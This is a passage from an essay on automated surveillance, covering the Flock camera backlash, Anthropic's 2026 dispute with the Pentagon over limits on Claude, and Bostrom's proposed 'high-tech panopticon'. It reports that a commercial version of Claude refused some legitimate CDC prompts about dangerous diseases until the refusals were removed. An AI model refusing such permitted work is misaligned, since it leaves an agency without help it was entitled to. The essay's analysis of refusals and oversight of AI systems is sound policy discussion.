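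The backlash against Flock's cameras counts against any simple claim that automation brings acceptance, and it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about road cameras in Europe and the United States. But it is not a clean test, because Flock's customers never promised that nobody would look. The police buy the system so that officers can search it, and reports of an officer tracking his wife made it easy for the public to picture a person watching. People who attack a camera may still believe that a machine with no human behind it would be harmless, but not believe that Flock's cameras work that way.

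Flock's cameras were already in thousands of American communities before the attacks that Cotton describes. Many drivers had probably never noticed them, and few had any say in buying them. This weakens an argument that a defender of the chain could make, that people let the cameras spread because a camera on a pole is less alarming than a policeman with a notebook at every junction. People who don't know about a system have not accepted it, although its operator benefits from their silence just as it would from their acceptance. To tell acceptance from ignorance, researchers would need to know what residents knew and thought before the cameras arrived, and nobody seems to have asked them.

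The attacks also don't show that most people object. A few people can destroy many cameras, whether or not their neighbours approve. The backlash does show that people may start resisting after a system is in place, which is harder than objecting before the purchase. By then the government may already hold years of travel records, and destroying cameras does not erase them.

Cotton's contrast between these cameras and chatbots suggests that the chain might work better with chatbots, whose records investigators may also be able to obtain. If surveillance grows fastest where people resist it least, more of it may come to depend on services they like using.

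### A supplier that refused

Software can replace employees who might object, but its supplier can object too, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Later that year the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

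The disagreement over surveillance was about what "lawful" covers. Amodei's public statement cited records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. He thought such uses were legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. Most of the limits American courts impose apply when a person looks at the data, so a promise to do only what is lawful leaves a lot of room for machine observation. An official could have a model profile millions of people from purchased records and read only the answers, probably without breaking any law.

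The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW. It objected to a company setting the terms. At a meeting on 24 February, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept or be labelled a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government might have compelled Anthropic to provide the model without restrictions.

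Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which was meant to keep the company out of defence work. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. It found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had still not decided in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed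 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

The government's side also has a serious argument about power. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. Benn and Lazar, who oppose unlimited state surveillance, share this concern about letting technology companies protect people's data from governments, because that leaves a few companies with enormous power that nobody has authorised.

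A republican could accept this and still want the company to be able to refuse. The company could decline to do something itself, but it could not make the government do anything, and the government could still buy elsewhere. The check was weak in any case. An analyst inside an agency at least knows what she has been asked to do, but the California court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The court also found that the restriction was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

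Hegseth also said that he had many other suppliers to choose from. When one of several suppliers refuses, the effect is like that of one person resigning from a large office, except that the replacement can start almost immediately. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. Staff at AI companies are among the people whose cooperation automated surveillance still needs, though there are far fewer of them than the Stasi had officers.

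The dispute is relevant to the last steps of the chain because it shows who is left to object once software does the work. It is little evidence of public acceptance. Polls at the time found that most Americans were worried about AI surveillance by the government, but neither that worry nor anyone's ease with machines settled the dispute.

### Could machines be the safer watchers?

Defenders of automation can argue instead that replacing watchers with software reduces the number of people who hold unchecked power over their fellow citizens. On this view, software is easier to restrict and audit than staff, and it has no personal motive to misuse its access, as an employee might by looking up a former partner.

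Software helps managers prevent abuse by individual employees, but it is much less help against abuse by the managers themselves. When the people in charge misuse the system, the check on them comes from below or from outside, and they control the software. They can change what it looks for overnight, in every office at once, without persuading thousands of employees that the new targets deserve it. The logs will record the new searches, but somebody independent has to be able to read them and act. For example, the version of Claude for national security work records risk scores for the prompts it receives, but the California court noted that Anthropic couldn't see them and that the safeguard couldn't intervene.

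A stronger proposal is to build AI models that refuse requests such as compiling a list of protesters. Human refusals are rare and unpredictable, but a well-trained model could refuse every time, in every copy, with no job to lose. If such refusals were reliable, automation might even add a check on surveillance that the Stasi never faced.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Removing the refusals was sensible, since a public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, but the episode shows that refusal depends on whoever can change the model. A government that trains its own system, or downloads one with public weights and retrains it, can remove any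 refusal it dislikes. Models also often receive only part of a task. A model might be asked to rank addresses by number of visitors without any indication that the visitors are dissidents, as might a clerk in a large bureaucracy.

The appeals court's ruling adds a legal obstacle, because the majority treated a supplier's ability to shape a model's behaviour through training as a potential security risk, whatever the supplier's motives. If that reasoning stands, training models to refuse certain government work may count against a company. Davidson and colleagues propose several measures that don't rely on a model refusing requests, including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control a government, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace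 a company that refuses, so the other measures are needed too.

### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a far-reaching case for machine observation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asked what would happen if somebody invented a weapon that could destroy a city and that almost anyone could make at home. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and ordinary policing would come too late because it follows the crime. Bostrom concluded that a civilisation in that position might survive only if it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent such attacks.

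To show what this could involve, he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes a feed to a human officer only when it detects something suspicious. He estimated that, at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He also acknowledged that it could help a tyranny entrench itself.

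The case for mass surveillance depends heavily on machine screening here. Most people would find it intolerable for officers to watch everybody's bedroom, and doing so would take billions of officers. If accurate software does the watching, most people's recordings never reach a person, and on the access account those people lose little or no privacy. That may seem a small sacrifice compared with the loss of cities.

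But having people review so little of the footage, which protects privacy in this scheme, also makes it dangerous. If the software raises one false positive per person per year, 8 billion people would generate about 22 million clips a day. At 500 clips per officer per day, about 44,000 officers could supervise the whole world, fewer than half the full-time staff the Stasi needed for East Germany. A more accurate system would protect privacy better on the access account, because fewer innocent people would be exposed to human review. It would also need fewer officers, so whoever controlled it would have fewer people to persuade.

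Bostrom's argument applies only if an ordinary person could make a city-destroying weapon at home, and nobody knows of such a weapon. Governments that built the surveillance system as a precaution would have its power immediately, even if the danger never arrived. They could change the software to look for labor strikes instead of weapons. A permanent worldwide tyranny would also be a catastrophe, so the risk of creating one should be weighed against the risk of losing cities.

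Many dangers can also be controlled without watching everyone. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can have machines screen this small number of purchases for sequences from dangerous viruses. Bostrom's case for watching everybody applies only where such targeted checks are impossible, as with a weapon made from things found in any kitchen.

A society in that position could try to restore some of the friction that automation removes. Designers could encrypt the recordings and divide the key between, say, a court, an opposition party and the agency, so that nobody could open a feed or change the list of targets alone. The landlord would again have to convince somebody before he could evict anyone. This would work only while the keyholders stayed independent and the government could not order a second system without a divided key.
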